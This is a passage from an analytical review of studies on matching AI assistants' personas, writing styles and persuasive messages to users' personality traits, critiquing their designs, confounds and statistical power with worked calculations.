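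A better control would be to have each participant chat with a persona matched to their own profile and with one matched to another participant's. If each profile is used once for its owner and once for another participant, both conditions contain the same personas and therefore have the same average warmth. Any advantage for a person's own persona must then come from the match. Eldagla and colleagues used this kind of control on rating data and found no advantage for people's own weights.

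The control would make the effect smaller, because a person usually differs less from a stranger than from their own inverse. Based on the averages and spreads in Rahman and Desai's sample, two random people are typically about 2.9 points apart across the five traits, while a person and their inverse are about 5.4 apart. So even if matching explained all of the 0.57, the advantage over a stranger's mirror would probably be about 0.3 or less. Castiello and colleagues calculated that 90 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.3, so an experiment of the size they ran could have had a fair chance of detecting it.

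The team also has links to OneReach.ai, a company that sells a platform for building conversational AI and could benefit from the finding. It funded a fellowship for two of the four researchers, and a third is its scientific adviser. In a blog post, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the team calls the fellowship the "catalyst" for the work. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the design or analysis. The confound is a better reason for doubt than the funding, because it would be there whoever had paid for the work.

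### Match scores in trip planning

Rahman and Desai studied a more ordinary use of an assistant, planning a day in New York. Their low-, medium- and high-expression assistants gave much the same advice in different styles. Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* includes their answers to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. All three suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low-expression assistant used about 20 words, the medium one about 40, and the high one nearly 50, beginning with the exclamation that Manhattan is "like a cultural playground!" The answers therefore differed in length as well as personality.

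The researchers gave each participant a match score for the assistant they had used:

match = 1 − √[Σ(P − C)²] / √80

P is the person's score on a trait, from 1 to 5. C is the assistant's setting, which is 1 on every trait for the low assistant, 3 for the medium and 5 for the high. The largest possible distance is √80 (a difference of 4 on all five traits), so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Someone with the sample's average scores (4.08, 3.73, 2.63, 4.02 and 3.48) differs from the medium assistant by 1.08, 0.73, −0.37, 1.02 and 0.48. The squared differences add up to 3.11, so the distance is 1.76 and the match score is 1 − 1.76/8.94 = .80. The same person scores .62 with the high assistant and .34 with the low one.

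| Assistant | Match for the average participant | Median match in the experiment | Average trust (1–7) | Average perceived intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | .34 | .30 | 5.30 | 3.88 |
| Medium | .80 | .72 | 5.79 | 4.31 |
| High | .62 | .54 | 5.52 | 3.82 |

By this formula, the medium assistant is the closest match for anyone whose five scores average between 2 and 4. The sample's average was 3.6, and roughly four in five people would fall in that range. The medium assistant was also the best liked, so match scores would correlate with ratings even if nobody cared about matching.

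Across all 150 people, match scores correlated between .23 and .30 with the six ratings, most strongly with likeability. If ratings depended only on which assistant a person used, then given each group's averages, match scores would still correlate roughly .13 with perceived intelligence, .16 with trust and .21 with how human the assistant seemed. The actual correlations were .25, .29 and .23, so differences between the assistants could account for half or more of each.

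Rahman and Desai checked this by adding the match score to a regression that already included the assistant. The score explained an additional 0.9 per cent of the variation in likeability, 1.2 per cent in enjoyment, 1.6 per cent in intention to adopt the assistant, 1.8 per cent in perceived intelligence and 2.5 per cent in trust. Only the result for trust was significant, and only barely. Its p-value is .049 for the improvement in the regression but .084 for the match score's coefficient. In an ordinary regression, these two values should be identical when a single predictor is added, so the result is a weak basis for any conclusion.

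The extra 1 to 2.5 per cent could still be real, because with 150 people the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that explains 1.6 per cent of the variation. The effect would be small, though, equivalent to a correlation of about .1 to .16. Using it to choose between two equally popular responses would pick the better one 53 to 55 per cent of the time, by the rule for converting correlations into decisions.

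The paper's other evidence for matching has the same flaw. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by how their traits differed from the assistant's, and the "Well-Aligned" group gave the highest ratings. But the groups largely overlap with the experimental conditions, since 77 per cent of the "Well-Aligned" group had used the medium assistant and 98 per cent of the "Globally-Misaligned" group had used the low one. The researchers also recommend matching on extraversion and emotional stability first, but they base this on single-trait correlations that pool all three conditions.

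One participant said the medium assistant's personality "meshed with mine", and the paper presents their match score of .65 as a close match. But the median score for that assistant was .72, so more than half of its users matched it more closely than this participant did.

Northeastern Global News reported that people prefer chatbots similar to themselves, but the study doesn't establish that. To test matching, the researchers would need assistants that are about equally popular but suit different people, such as one high in extraversion and low in conscientiousness, and another with the reverse. Their prompting method can already produce such assistants. When they tested it on all 243 combinations of low, medium and high trait levels, the model's questionnaire answers fell in the intended range for 92 per cent of the settings.

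### Randomising the assistant's traits

Two larger experiments avoid the confound by assigning the assistant's traits at random and estimating main effects separately from interactions. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 Americans with GPT-4o to create advertisements for a think tank in 40 minutes. They set each of an assistant's Big Five traits to high or low, independently of the others. Pairing each of the five human traits with each of the five assistant traits gives 25 interactions to estimate.

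Afterwards, participants rated how well the teamwork had gone, which is the study's closest measure to a preference. None of the 25 interactions was significant after correction for the number of tests, and the largest were about 0.2 standard deviations. This is fairly weak evidence against matching because each participant's traits came from a ten-item questionnaire and the prompts barely changed how the assistants wrote. Assistants prompted to be high or low in a trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the language features meant to reveal it.

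Some pairings did affect how other people rated the quality of the advertisements. The largest effect was that extraverted participants made worse advertisements with a conscientious assistant, by 0.39 standard deviations. That figure compares the lowest possible extraversion score with the highest, so the difference between most people would be far smaller. Conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious assistant, but so did people high in openness. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are too coarse to explain which pairings help, and acknowledge that they couldn't fully predict the good ones in advance. A developer would have to find them by experiment, perhaps for each new task and model, and users might not enjoy the pairings that improve their work.

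*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tested extraversion alone, with a much stronger manipulation. In the preregistered experiment, 1,000 British adults discussed a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 chat model for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be extraverted or introverted, and to support or oppose the motion. As a check, they simulated conversations, and another model identified the intended personality in 47 of 50.

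The result contradicts similarity-attraction, which predicts that introverts would prefer the introverted assistant. Introverts were less satisfied with that assistant than extraverts were, and the two groups were about equally satisfied with the extraverted one. Satisfaction with the introverted assistant rose by about 0.24 for each additional point of extraversion on a five-point scale. (The paper labels this figure r, but its interval is too wide for a correlation among some 500 people, so it is probably a slope.) Average satisfaction was 3.60 with the extraverted assistant and 3.37 with the introverted one. At 0.24 per point, someone about one point above average in extraversion would be equally satisfied with both. Less extraverted people would be more satisfied with the extraverted assistant, and the difference would be largest for introverts.

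Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts find it harder to keep a conversation going when the assistant is also reserved. They add that people may be used to extraverted assistants, since most language models sound that way.

This is hard to reconcile with the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, where matching the user's extraversion appeared to help. The British study was ten times as large and preregistered, so it deserves more weight. Both results could still be right, because a friendly chat and a debate require different things from an assistant, and in a Glasgow study the assistant people preferred changed with the task. But if the best match reverses from one kind of conversation to another, matching would be of little use for setting a user's assistant permanently.

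Shared opinions mattered more than shared personality. People gave higher ratings for trust, competence and satisfaction to an assistant that argued for their own side. The standardised effect on satisfaction was .16 for sharing an opinion and −.05 for sharing a personality. The researchers had measured each opinion with four questions about the topic under discussion, so Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would predict this result. However, developers may not want to match an assistant's opinions to the user's, because participants changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive.

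## Studies of which models and writing styles different people rate higher

Most people use assistants that are not matched to their personality. Ordinary responses still differ a lot in tone, detail and vocabulary, so if traits shape preferences, people with different trait scores should rate the same responses differently. Studying ordinary responses also avoids the problem with mirror personas, because the researcher doesn't build the response from the user's own profile. However, the two studies that report the clearest personality effects had only 32 and 10 participants.

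### GPT-4 or Claude

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with different personalities find different models more helpful. They sorted 32 university students into four types with the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire that condenses the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator. Rationals are analytical problem-solvers, Idealists are imaginative and driven by values, Guardians are responsible and attentive to detail, and Artisans are adaptable and like to act.

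There were eight students of each type. Four used GPT-4 and four used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through an interface that hid which model it was. Each student completed four tasks with the same model: answering questions about a spreadsheet of student loans, writing poems, improving an email to a professor, and identifying a lost city from clues. After each task they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Averaging the four tasks gives these results:

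| Type | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4.31 | 3.56 | +0.75 |
| Idealist | 3.63 | 4.38 | −0.75 |
| Guardian | 3.81 | 3.63 | +0.19 |
| Artisan | 3.69 | 3.56 | +0.13 |

Yunusov and colleagues report that Rationals favoured GPT-4 (d = 1.31) and Idealists favoured Claude (d = 1.44), where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The two models had almost the same average rating across all participants. If the result held up, a developer could use a short questionnaire to direct people to the model they would like better.

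But nobody in the study used both models, so it didn't measure anyone's preference between them. A person's habit of rating everything high therefore affects the comparison, and with four people in each group the effect can be large. A single Rational who rated Claude three points lower than they otherwise would have on every task would produce the whole gap of 0.75.

The uncertainty is easy to work out. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of d is approximately

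√[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁·n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

With four people in each group and d = 1.31, the standard error is √(0.5 + 0.107) = 0.78, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.8. The interval for the Idealists runs from about −0.1 to 3.0, so both include zero. The formula is rough for groups this small, but the differences are also not significant at the 5 per cent level in an ordinary t-test on the same figures, with p-values of about .11 and .09.

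Even these intervals rely on the published d values, which probably don't measure differences relative to the variation between people. Both values can be reproduced exactly by treating the four task averages as the observations (3.75, 4.5, 4 and 5 for Rationals with GPT-4). The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but d calculated this way would be large because the tasks got similar average ratings, whether or not the students agreed with each other. Among students of the same type using the same model, ratings on a single task typically had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The standard deviation of their four-task averages would therefore be between 0.5, if their ratings on different tasks were unrelated, and 1.1, if each student rated every task the same. The real d would then be roughly 0.7 to 1.4.

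Even this range is uncertain because the published standard deviations contain errors. The paper gives 2.30 for the Rationals who used Claude on the spreadsheet task, but four ratings between 1 and 5 that average 2.75 can't have a standard deviation above 2.06.

The evidence is somewhat better for the difference between the two gaps, which matters most. That difference is 1.5 points, and its p-value is about .02 if the published d values are taken at face value. But four types make six possible pairs, and Rationals and Idealists stand out because they turned out to be the most opposed. Correcting for six comparisons raises the p-value to about .11.

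Differences in how students wrote their prompts could also explain some of the gaps. Some of the largest differences between the models were on the spreadsheet task. On that task, students who wrote concise prompts (122 words on average) were more likely to get correct answers than students who wrote long ones (322 words on average), which typically included large parts of the data. In a group of four, one or two students who pasted in the data could lower a model's rating for reasons unrelated to taste.

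An automated analysis of the students' written comments found the same pattern as the ratings. The comments came from the same 32 people and were about the same sessions, so this doesn't count as a replication.

### What types lose

Yunusov and colleagues chose types over the Big Five because they wanted balanced groups, and they argue that a study using continuous traits would need an impractically large sample. But using types requires a larger sample than using continuous traits, because sorting people into types discards information. A regression can use each person's exact score and needs no groups. A Rational who barely leans towards thinking over feeling gets the same label as one who leans that way on every item, and a different label from an Idealist with almost the same answers.

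The loss is easiest to calculate for a single trait split at its average. If standardised scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with a "high" or "low" label equals their average distance from zero, √(2/π) ≈ .80. A trait that correlates .20 with a preference therefore correlates only .16 once the researcher replaces the scores with labels. Detecting the weaker correlation takes about 306 people instead of 194.

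Types would be the better choice if people fell into distinct groups, or if preferences changed abruptly at some point on the scale. But Yunusov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that personality is a spectrum. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) lists the underlying questionnaire, the Myers–Briggs, among approaches that practitioners use but that lack robust empirical validation.

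### Nine styles and ten people

*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) studied writing style instead of whole models. The researchers first analyzed three public datasets of people's choices between pairs of responses. More informative responses were more likely to be chosen in two datasets but not clearly in the third, and friendliness helped in only one. Those datasets contain no trait scores, so the researchers ran an experiment to test whether personality could explain such differences.

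Ten British adults in their twenties filled in the ten-item personality scale by Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann and a scale of trust in language models. They then adjusted answers to three questions, such as why people like to share memes with friends. GPT-4o mini had written a basic answer to each question and rewritten it for every combination of nine style features, each at three levels, producing 59,049 texts (3 × 3⁹). The features were information richness, formatting, vocabulary complexity, figurative language, friendliness, interactiveness (such as asking follow-up questions), authoritativeness, persuasiveness and active voice.

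Participants moved one slider at a time. Its three positions showed the same answer with, for example, simple, moderate or difficult vocabulary, while the other eight features stayed fixed. Participants picked the version they liked best, and the next slider started from that answer. The interface hid the feature names. After enough rounds, the settings should move towards the styles a person likes, without their having to compare thousands of texts.

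For each trait, Chevi and colleagues then fitted what they call a moderated regression:

log-odds of preferring A to B = β₀ + Σ βₖ·xₖ + Σ γₖ·xₖ·z

Here xₖ is the difference between the two responses on style k, and z is the person's trait score. The β weights correspond to b in the preference equation, and the γ weights to the trait's row in W. Suppose complexity has β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 for openness. The weight on complex wording is then 0.4 for someone one standard deviation above average in openness and −0.2 for someone one standard deviation below, so the first person would prefer the more complex version and the second the simpler one. The change in style weights with a trait is the right thing to estimate, and few other studies have estimated it from choices between versions of the same answer.

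| People with higher scores on | Liked more | Liked less |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Authoritativeness | Figurative language |
| Extraversion | | Figurative language, richness, complexity, friendliness, active voice |
| Neuroticism | Figurative language, active voice | Authoritativeness, interactiveness |
| Openness | Figurative language, complexity, authoritativeness | |
| Trust in language models | Active voice | Figurative language, interactiveness |

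Some of these results are intuitive, such as curious people liking more complex wording. Others are surprising. Extraverts preferred less friendly writing, which seems to conflict with Castiello and colleagues' finding that extraverts liked an extraverted persona more than other people did.

Six traits and nine styles make 54 tests, so about three should be significant at p < .05 by chance. The table lists 17, but the tests overstate the evidence because the regression treats all 162 usable choices (out of 600 collected) as independent evidence about traits. Those choices came from only ten people, who had at most ten different openness scores. If the most open participant happened to like long words for reasons unrelated to openness, the regression would count each of that person's choices (participants averaged about 16) as new evidence of a link between openness and long words.

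More choices per person wouldn't solve this. For n people who each make m choices, the squared standard error of a trait's effect on taste is roughly

(τ² + s²/m) / n

where τ is how much tastes vary between people with the same trait score, and s is the noise in a single choice. Collecting more choices shrinks only the second term. With τ = 1 and s = 4, ten people making 16 choices each give a standard error of 0.45, and ten people making 1,600 choices each still give 0.32. Spreading the original 160 choices over 160 people gives 0.33, about as good as the 16,000 choices from ten people.

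Even if the researchers knew all ten people's tastes perfectly, a trait would have to correlate at least .63 with a taste to reach significance. An observed correlation of .2 would have a 95 per cent interval from −.49 to .74, so the true correlation could plausibly be negative, zero or positive.

The 17 results aren't independent findings either. Figurative language appears in every row, so one or two participants with strong feelings about metaphors could have produced all five of those results. Chevi and colleagues also point out that extraversion and neuroticism have opposite effects. If the extraverts among the ten participants also scored low on neuroticism, the results for the two traits count the same pattern twice.

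Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary and ask readers to interpret it cautiously. The method is much better than the sample, and the study is well worth repeating with a few hundred people.

### Feedback on biology homework

In a larger study, *Which Feedback Works for Whom?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) gave 321 first-year students at a Japanese high school seven multiple-choice biology questions as winter homework. GPT-5 had written feedback on every possible answer in six styles: a neutral baseline, highlighted keywords, concrete steps for revising, extra university-level material, complete coverage of the relevant points, and praise. The system chose the style at random. Students rated the feedback on six criteria, such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding, and kept answering each question until they got it right.

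The students had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. An algorithm grouped students with similar profiles into three clusters: one fairly extraverted and agreeable but less open and conscientious, one introverted and neurotic, and one high on everything except neuroticism. Ratings differed significantly between the clusters on all six criteria. In follow-up tests, the introverted and neurotic cluster's ratings differed from those of both other clusters on trustworthiness, new knowledge and quality of expression.

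These tests compare how each cluster rated feedback overall, so they don't help anyone choose between praise and keywords. That would require testing whether the difference between two styles of feedback changes from cluster to cluster, and the researchers report no such test. Clusters also have the drawbacks of types. Because they combine traits, any result for the second cluster could come from introversion, neuroticism or both.

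The average ratings suggest more agreement than disagreement among the three clusters. All three rated the highlighted keywords well and praise relatively low. The neurotic cluster rated praise especially low for ease of understanding and for making the key points clear. A developer who set W by intuition, guessing that anxious students want encouragement, would have sent those students the wrong feedback. Praise might also have hurt their work, since students in general corrected a wrong answer on the next try 66 per cent of the time after neutral feedback and 47 per cent after praise.

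### Styles that most people agree about

Dregger and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 395 German-speaking participants. They didn't measure the participants' own Big Five traits, so the results can't show whether those traits affect which responses people prefer. The results do show how large the average effect of a style can be, which determines how strong such an interaction would have to be to matter.

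In the first experiment, 172 people got film recommendations from a GPT-4o chatbot. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.77 when the chatbot used aggressive humour, 3.51 when it used friendly humour, 3.69 when it was serious and 3.68 when it had no personality instructions. The gap between aggressive and serious is about one standard deviation. If people's preferences for serious over aggressive had a similar standard deviation, a trait that correlated .2 with that preference would predict that someone prefers the aggressive chatbot only if they were at least five standard deviations from average on the trait.

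The second experiment showed 88 people a video of a chatbot handling a package return. Their willingness to recommend the chatbot averaged 9.31 out of 10 for the most service-minded version, 8.21 for ordinary GPT-4o responses and 2.14 for the least service-minded version. In the third experiment, 135 people checked suspicious emails with a chatbot that sounded more or less robotic. They noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their experience or on whether they trusted the recommendation (p = .75 for the two together). So people may agree strongly about some styles and hardly care about others, and in either case there would be few differences between people for a questionnaire to predict.

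The other user characteristics that the researchers measured mostly failed to predict how people perceived the chatbot's personality. Comfort with technology made no significant difference in the second or third experiment. A tendency to see human qualities in objects had no significant overall effect in the first experiment, but in the third, people with more of this tendency saw the chatbot as more manipulative and controlling. These analyses concern perception, so how much people like a chatbot could still depend on the user in other ways.

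The third experiment also raises a problem for any system that matches a user's Big Five profile to an assistant's. Participants rated the chatbot on a short Big Five questionnaire, and their answers to items meant to measure the same trait were only weakly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was between .25 and .53, below the common minimum of .70. People may not see chatbots in terms of the five traits. The four versions may also have differed too little in extraversion or openness to produce consistent answers, since the researchers varied only how artificial the chatbot seemed.

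A model's own questionnaire answers are a poor substitute for users' ratings. Rahman and Desai had four leading models complete a 20-item Big Five form 30 times each without personality instructions, and the profiles were repeatable. But Dregger and colleagues describe work by Contreras on 25 models, whose self-reports were consistent but generally did not predict how human observers rated their behaviour.

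### How many people a test needs

Let r be the correlation between people's trait scores and how much more they like response A than response B. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The number of people required is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

Arctanh transforms correlations so that their standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. 1.96 is the threshold for significance at p < .05, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of passing it.

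This assumes that everyone rates both responses. If each person sees only one, as in the study by Yunusov and colleagues, the study needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people, where ρ is the correlation between the ratings one person would give to the two responses. If ρ = .5, it needs four times as many. Testing many traits and styles also increases the number of people needed, because each result must pass a stricter significance threshold.

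| True r | Everyone rates both | Each person rates one (ρ = .5) | Everyone rates both, corrected for 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 783 | about 3,100 | 1,717 |
| .2 | 194 | about 780 | 423 |
| .3 | 85 | about 340 | 183 |

Error in the trait scores or the ratings makes r smaller, so a study with a ten-item questionnaire needs more people still.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. If the true correlation is .2, a study of ten people has about an 8 per cent chance of a significant result, and any significant correlation will be at least .63, more than three times too large. One would therefore expect large published effects from very small studies even if traits matter only slightly.

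If each of the 321 students in the feedback study had rated both styles being compared, a single planned test could detect an interaction as small as about .16. Because styles were assigned at random over seven questions, many students will have missed one of the two, so the smallest detectable interaction is larger than that. Still, Furuhashi and colleagues already have the trait scores and the ratings, so they could run the test without recruiting anyone.

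## Randomised tests of messages tailored to personality

Advertisers and psychologists have tested matching messages to personality traits on far more people than any study of AI assistants has included. The largest campaign reached more than three million people. These tests measure whether a message changed what people bought, did or believed, not whether they wanted it. They are still useful because they can show whether people with different traits respond best to different texts.

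### The test that learning styles failed

Many teachers believe that teaching should match pupils' learning styles, with diagrams for "visual" learners and text for "verbal" learners. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork, 2008) reviewed the evidence and set out what a study must do to support this belief. The study must sort pupils by style, randomly assign a teaching method within each group and give everyone the same test. The results must then show a crossover interaction, where the best method for one group is not the best for the other.

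An invented example shows why they insisted on the crossover. Suppose visual learners score 80 with diagrams and 60 with text, while verbal learners score 75 with diagrams and 70 with text. Both groups score higher with diagrams, so the school should give everyone diagrams, which would bring the average to 77.5. But a study that compared only matched pupils, who average 75, with mismatched pupils, who average 67.5, would seem to support matching.

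Pashler and colleagues found almost no studies that showed the required pattern, and several well-designed studies contradicted it. They also found ample evidence that people have preferences about how they receive information. Learning styles are therefore a poor guide to what helps pupils learn, but they could still partly predict what pupils like.

### Facebook advertisements for introverts and extraverts

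*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of personality matching. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by trait, so the researchers used Likes. From a database of users who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire, they picked the ten Likes whose fans scored highest on a trait and the ten whose fans scored lowest. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introversion, and "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion.

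The first campaign showed ads for a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The second advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed it. In each campaign, the researchers showed an ad written for high scorers and an ad written for low scorers to both kinds of audience. The published counts give these rates:

| Audience | Outcome | Ad for low scorers | Ad for high scorers |
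|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Purchases per 100,000 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Purchases per 100,000 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Low openness | Installs per 10,000 | 96 | 41 |
| High openness | Installs per 10,000 | 54 | 48 |
| Low openness | Clicks per 10,000 | 163 | 125 |
| High openness | Clicks per 10,000 | 106 | 146 |

Women who saw the ad that matched their audience were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw the other ad. However, an advertiser who knew nothing about personality would show everyone the ad that sold best overall, which was the introverted one. If the two audiences were the same size, that ad alone would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching, so knowing the trait would have raised purchases by about 11 per cent, not 54. All of that gain comes from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after the extraverted ad and 90 after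 the introverted one, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ .10).

Installs in the second campaign follow the same pattern as the example of the invented pupils. Matched ads produced 31 per cent more installs than mismatched ones, but the low-openness ad did at least as well as the other ad in both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked about as well as matching. Clicks in the same campaign do show a crossover, with each audience clicking significantly more often on the ad matched to it. In the first campaign, however, matching made no difference to clicks. Whether the ads pass Pashler's test therefore depends on the outcome and the campaign.

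The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day got 1.3 times the click rate of the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. The campaign tested only this audience, so it can't show whether extraverts would also have preferred the calmer ad.

None of these outcomes measures which response people prefer. In the first campaign, about one woman in 8,000 bought something, and the data don't show what the others thought of either ad. People may also click out of annoyance, just as they may reply to posts on X for that reason.

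The link to a personality inventory is also loose. A single Like is a crude measure of personality, so Matz and colleagues can fairly call their estimates conservative, but they also picked the most extreme Likes, which pushes the effects up. Likes also reflect interests as well as traits. One of the Likes that marked low openness was "Farm Town", a game, and its fans may respond differently to game advertising regardless of their openness.

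### Who saw which ad

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. Facebook's algorithm predicts who in an advertiser's selected audience is likely to respond to each ad and favours those people, rather than choosing at random. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people within it.

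For example, suppose a fifth of an audience are keen puzzle players, 2 per cent of whom install the app whichever ad they see, while only 0.2 per cent of everyone else installs it. If one ad reaches a typical cross-section of this audience, 0.56 per cent of the people who see it will install the app. If the algorithm shows the other ad to a group in which two-fifths are keen players, 0.92 per cent will install it, even though the wording made no difference.

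The original team replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They can reasonably argue that if one ad reached better customers in every audience, that advantage would cancel out of the interaction between ad and audience. To explain the results, the algorithm would have to find better customers specifically when the ad matched the audience. The results also held after the researchers controlled for age and, in the second campaign, gender.

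But Facebook has far more data on its users than their age and gender, and it could well have shown each combination of ad and audience to different kinds of people. In the second campaign, 18,210 people in the low-openness audience saw the low-openness ad and only 8,926 saw the other one. That gap doesn't prove that the two groups differed in kind, since the ads may have cost different amounts to show. Still, the campaigns are closer to field comparisons than to randomised experiments, and I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effects.

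Facebook's own testing tools would not have solved the problem. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that platforms show each ad to a different, optimised mix of users even during a test. A cleaner method is to intervene on the user's side, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) did in a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users. The users installed a browser extension that could replace targeted ads with untargeted ones, and clicks fell sharply without targeting. Ordinary targeting, which needs no personality questionnaire, is therefore a strong competitor to any trait score, and its effect is large enough to distort a comparison between two ads.

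Sharp and colleagues argued that the 2017 findings refute psychological targeting, but Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected that argument in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The campaign's install results give the argument some support, but its click results don't.

### The pooled effect of matching motives

Laboratory and survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researcher decides who sees which message. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total. The messages appealed to people's goals, needs or values. For example, messages to volunteers stressed networking if they wanted company and the public good if they had altruistic aims. Matched messages were more persuasive than the comparison messages by an average of r = .20 (95 per cent interval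 .18 to .22). Matching on other characteristics, such as age or beliefs about health, usually produces an effect below r = .10.

| Kind of comparison | Average r |
|---|---|
| Message matched to the person | .17 |
| Message matched to the context | .22 |
| Researchers measured the motive | .17 |
| Researchers inferred it, for example from nationality | .14 |
| Researchers induced it | .22 |
| Matched message against a generic one | .17 |
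| Matched message against one that conflicts with the motive | .30 |

The rows relevant to an inventory are those for measured motives and generic messages, which both show an effect of .17. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the matched message is more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the generic one about 60 per cent of the time. The figure is 67 per cent when the comparison is with a conflicting message, but nobody would deliberately send one.

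Matching a message to its context, such as promoting chocolate for its taste and yoghurt for its nutrients, requires no knowledge of the reader. It worked slightly better than matching to the person, but this difference comes from comparing separate studies, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues treat it as preliminary. The closest equivalent for an assistant is fitting the reply to the request.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Most of the 95 per cent prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new study would fall, run from −.20 or lower to above .50. A developer who tried matching on a new topic could easily find that it did nothing or backfired. Many of the interaction results are also close to the threshold for significance, which may mean that researchers published favourable results more often.

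In a later experiment, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, measured the benefit of a matched message separately from the harm of a mismatched one. They showed 1,101 American adults a liberal, conservative or neutral ad for a fictional organisation that worked on crime and relations with the police. According to their regression, compared with the neutral ad, strongly liberal people rated the organisation 0.23 standard deviations higher after the liberal ad and 1.33 lower after the conservative one, while strongly conservative people rated it 0.35 higher after the conservative ad and 0.76 lower after the liberal one.

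Moderates responded best to the neutral ad, and other ads did better only towards the ends of the seven-point political scale. The regression lines cross at about 2.4 and 5.7, so the neutral ad was the best choice for more than half of the sample, which the researchers had recruited evenly across the scale.

Errors in the scores matter more when mismatches do this much harm. Suppose a system has to choose an ad for a reader who is either strongly liberal or strongly conservative. The liberal ad would be a better choice than the neutral one only if the system were more than about 77 per cent sure that the reader was liberal. A trait that correlates .2 with a preference predicts it with only 56 per cent accuracy. Politics is also an unusually favourable case for matching, since Americans tend to know their own side and dislike appeals from the other. There is little reason to expect openness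 or agreeableness to divide readers as sharply.

How much people are persuaded can also differ from how much they like what they read, as it did in Eder and colleagues' debates. A message can change someone's opinion, as the sender wanted, even though the reader might have preferred a different message.

### Does personal data improve an AI-written message?

Language models made it easy to write a separate message for each personality, and studies from 2024 reported encouraging results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* had people rate iPhone ads that ChatGPT had written to appeal to particular traits. Ratings of an ad's effectiveness rose with the rater's score on the trait it targeted, by 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extraversion and 0.24 for openness. After the extraverted ad, people were also willing to pay about $33 more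 for the phone for each standard deviation of extraversion. The analysis controlled for each person's average rating of all the ads, so a habit of rating everything high can't explain this. This is decent evidence that ads and personality interact, but a slope for one ad doesn't show that another ad would have been better for low scorers.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also from 2024, extended the idea to political ads matched to people's openness. A 2025 follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched ads kept their advantage even when people knew about the targeting. But it compared matched ads with mismatched ones, and the political experiment above shows how much of such a gap can come from mismatched ads being less persuasive.

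Developers need to know whether using personal data works better than writing one good message for everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. Changing how a model was trained increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The study again measured changes in political opinion, so it shows only that personal data added little to persuasion.

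### Physical-activity messages with and without the Big Five

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a response preference, because participants rated AI-written messages with and without trait information. The 90 participants were sedentary but intended to be active. Each recalled five moments from the past week and described them in 20 details, including mood, location, weather and what was stopping them from exercising.

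GPT-4o then handled each moment in eight ways, using four methods, each with and without the participant's Big Five traits. The methods were a simple prompt, a prompt with examples of earlier participants' feedback, a prompt with feedback from similar situations, and a model fine-tuned on the feedback. Each version first decided whether a message was appropriate and, if so, wrote one. The 3,600 decisions led to 2,345 messages, or about 26 per person. Participants rated each message on qualities such as personal relevance, appropriateness and professionalism, and on the emotions it caused.

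The analysis separated two effects. Leaving out the control variables, it can be written as

rating(i,m) = a(i) + β₁·[t(i,m) − T(i)] + β₂·T(i) + error

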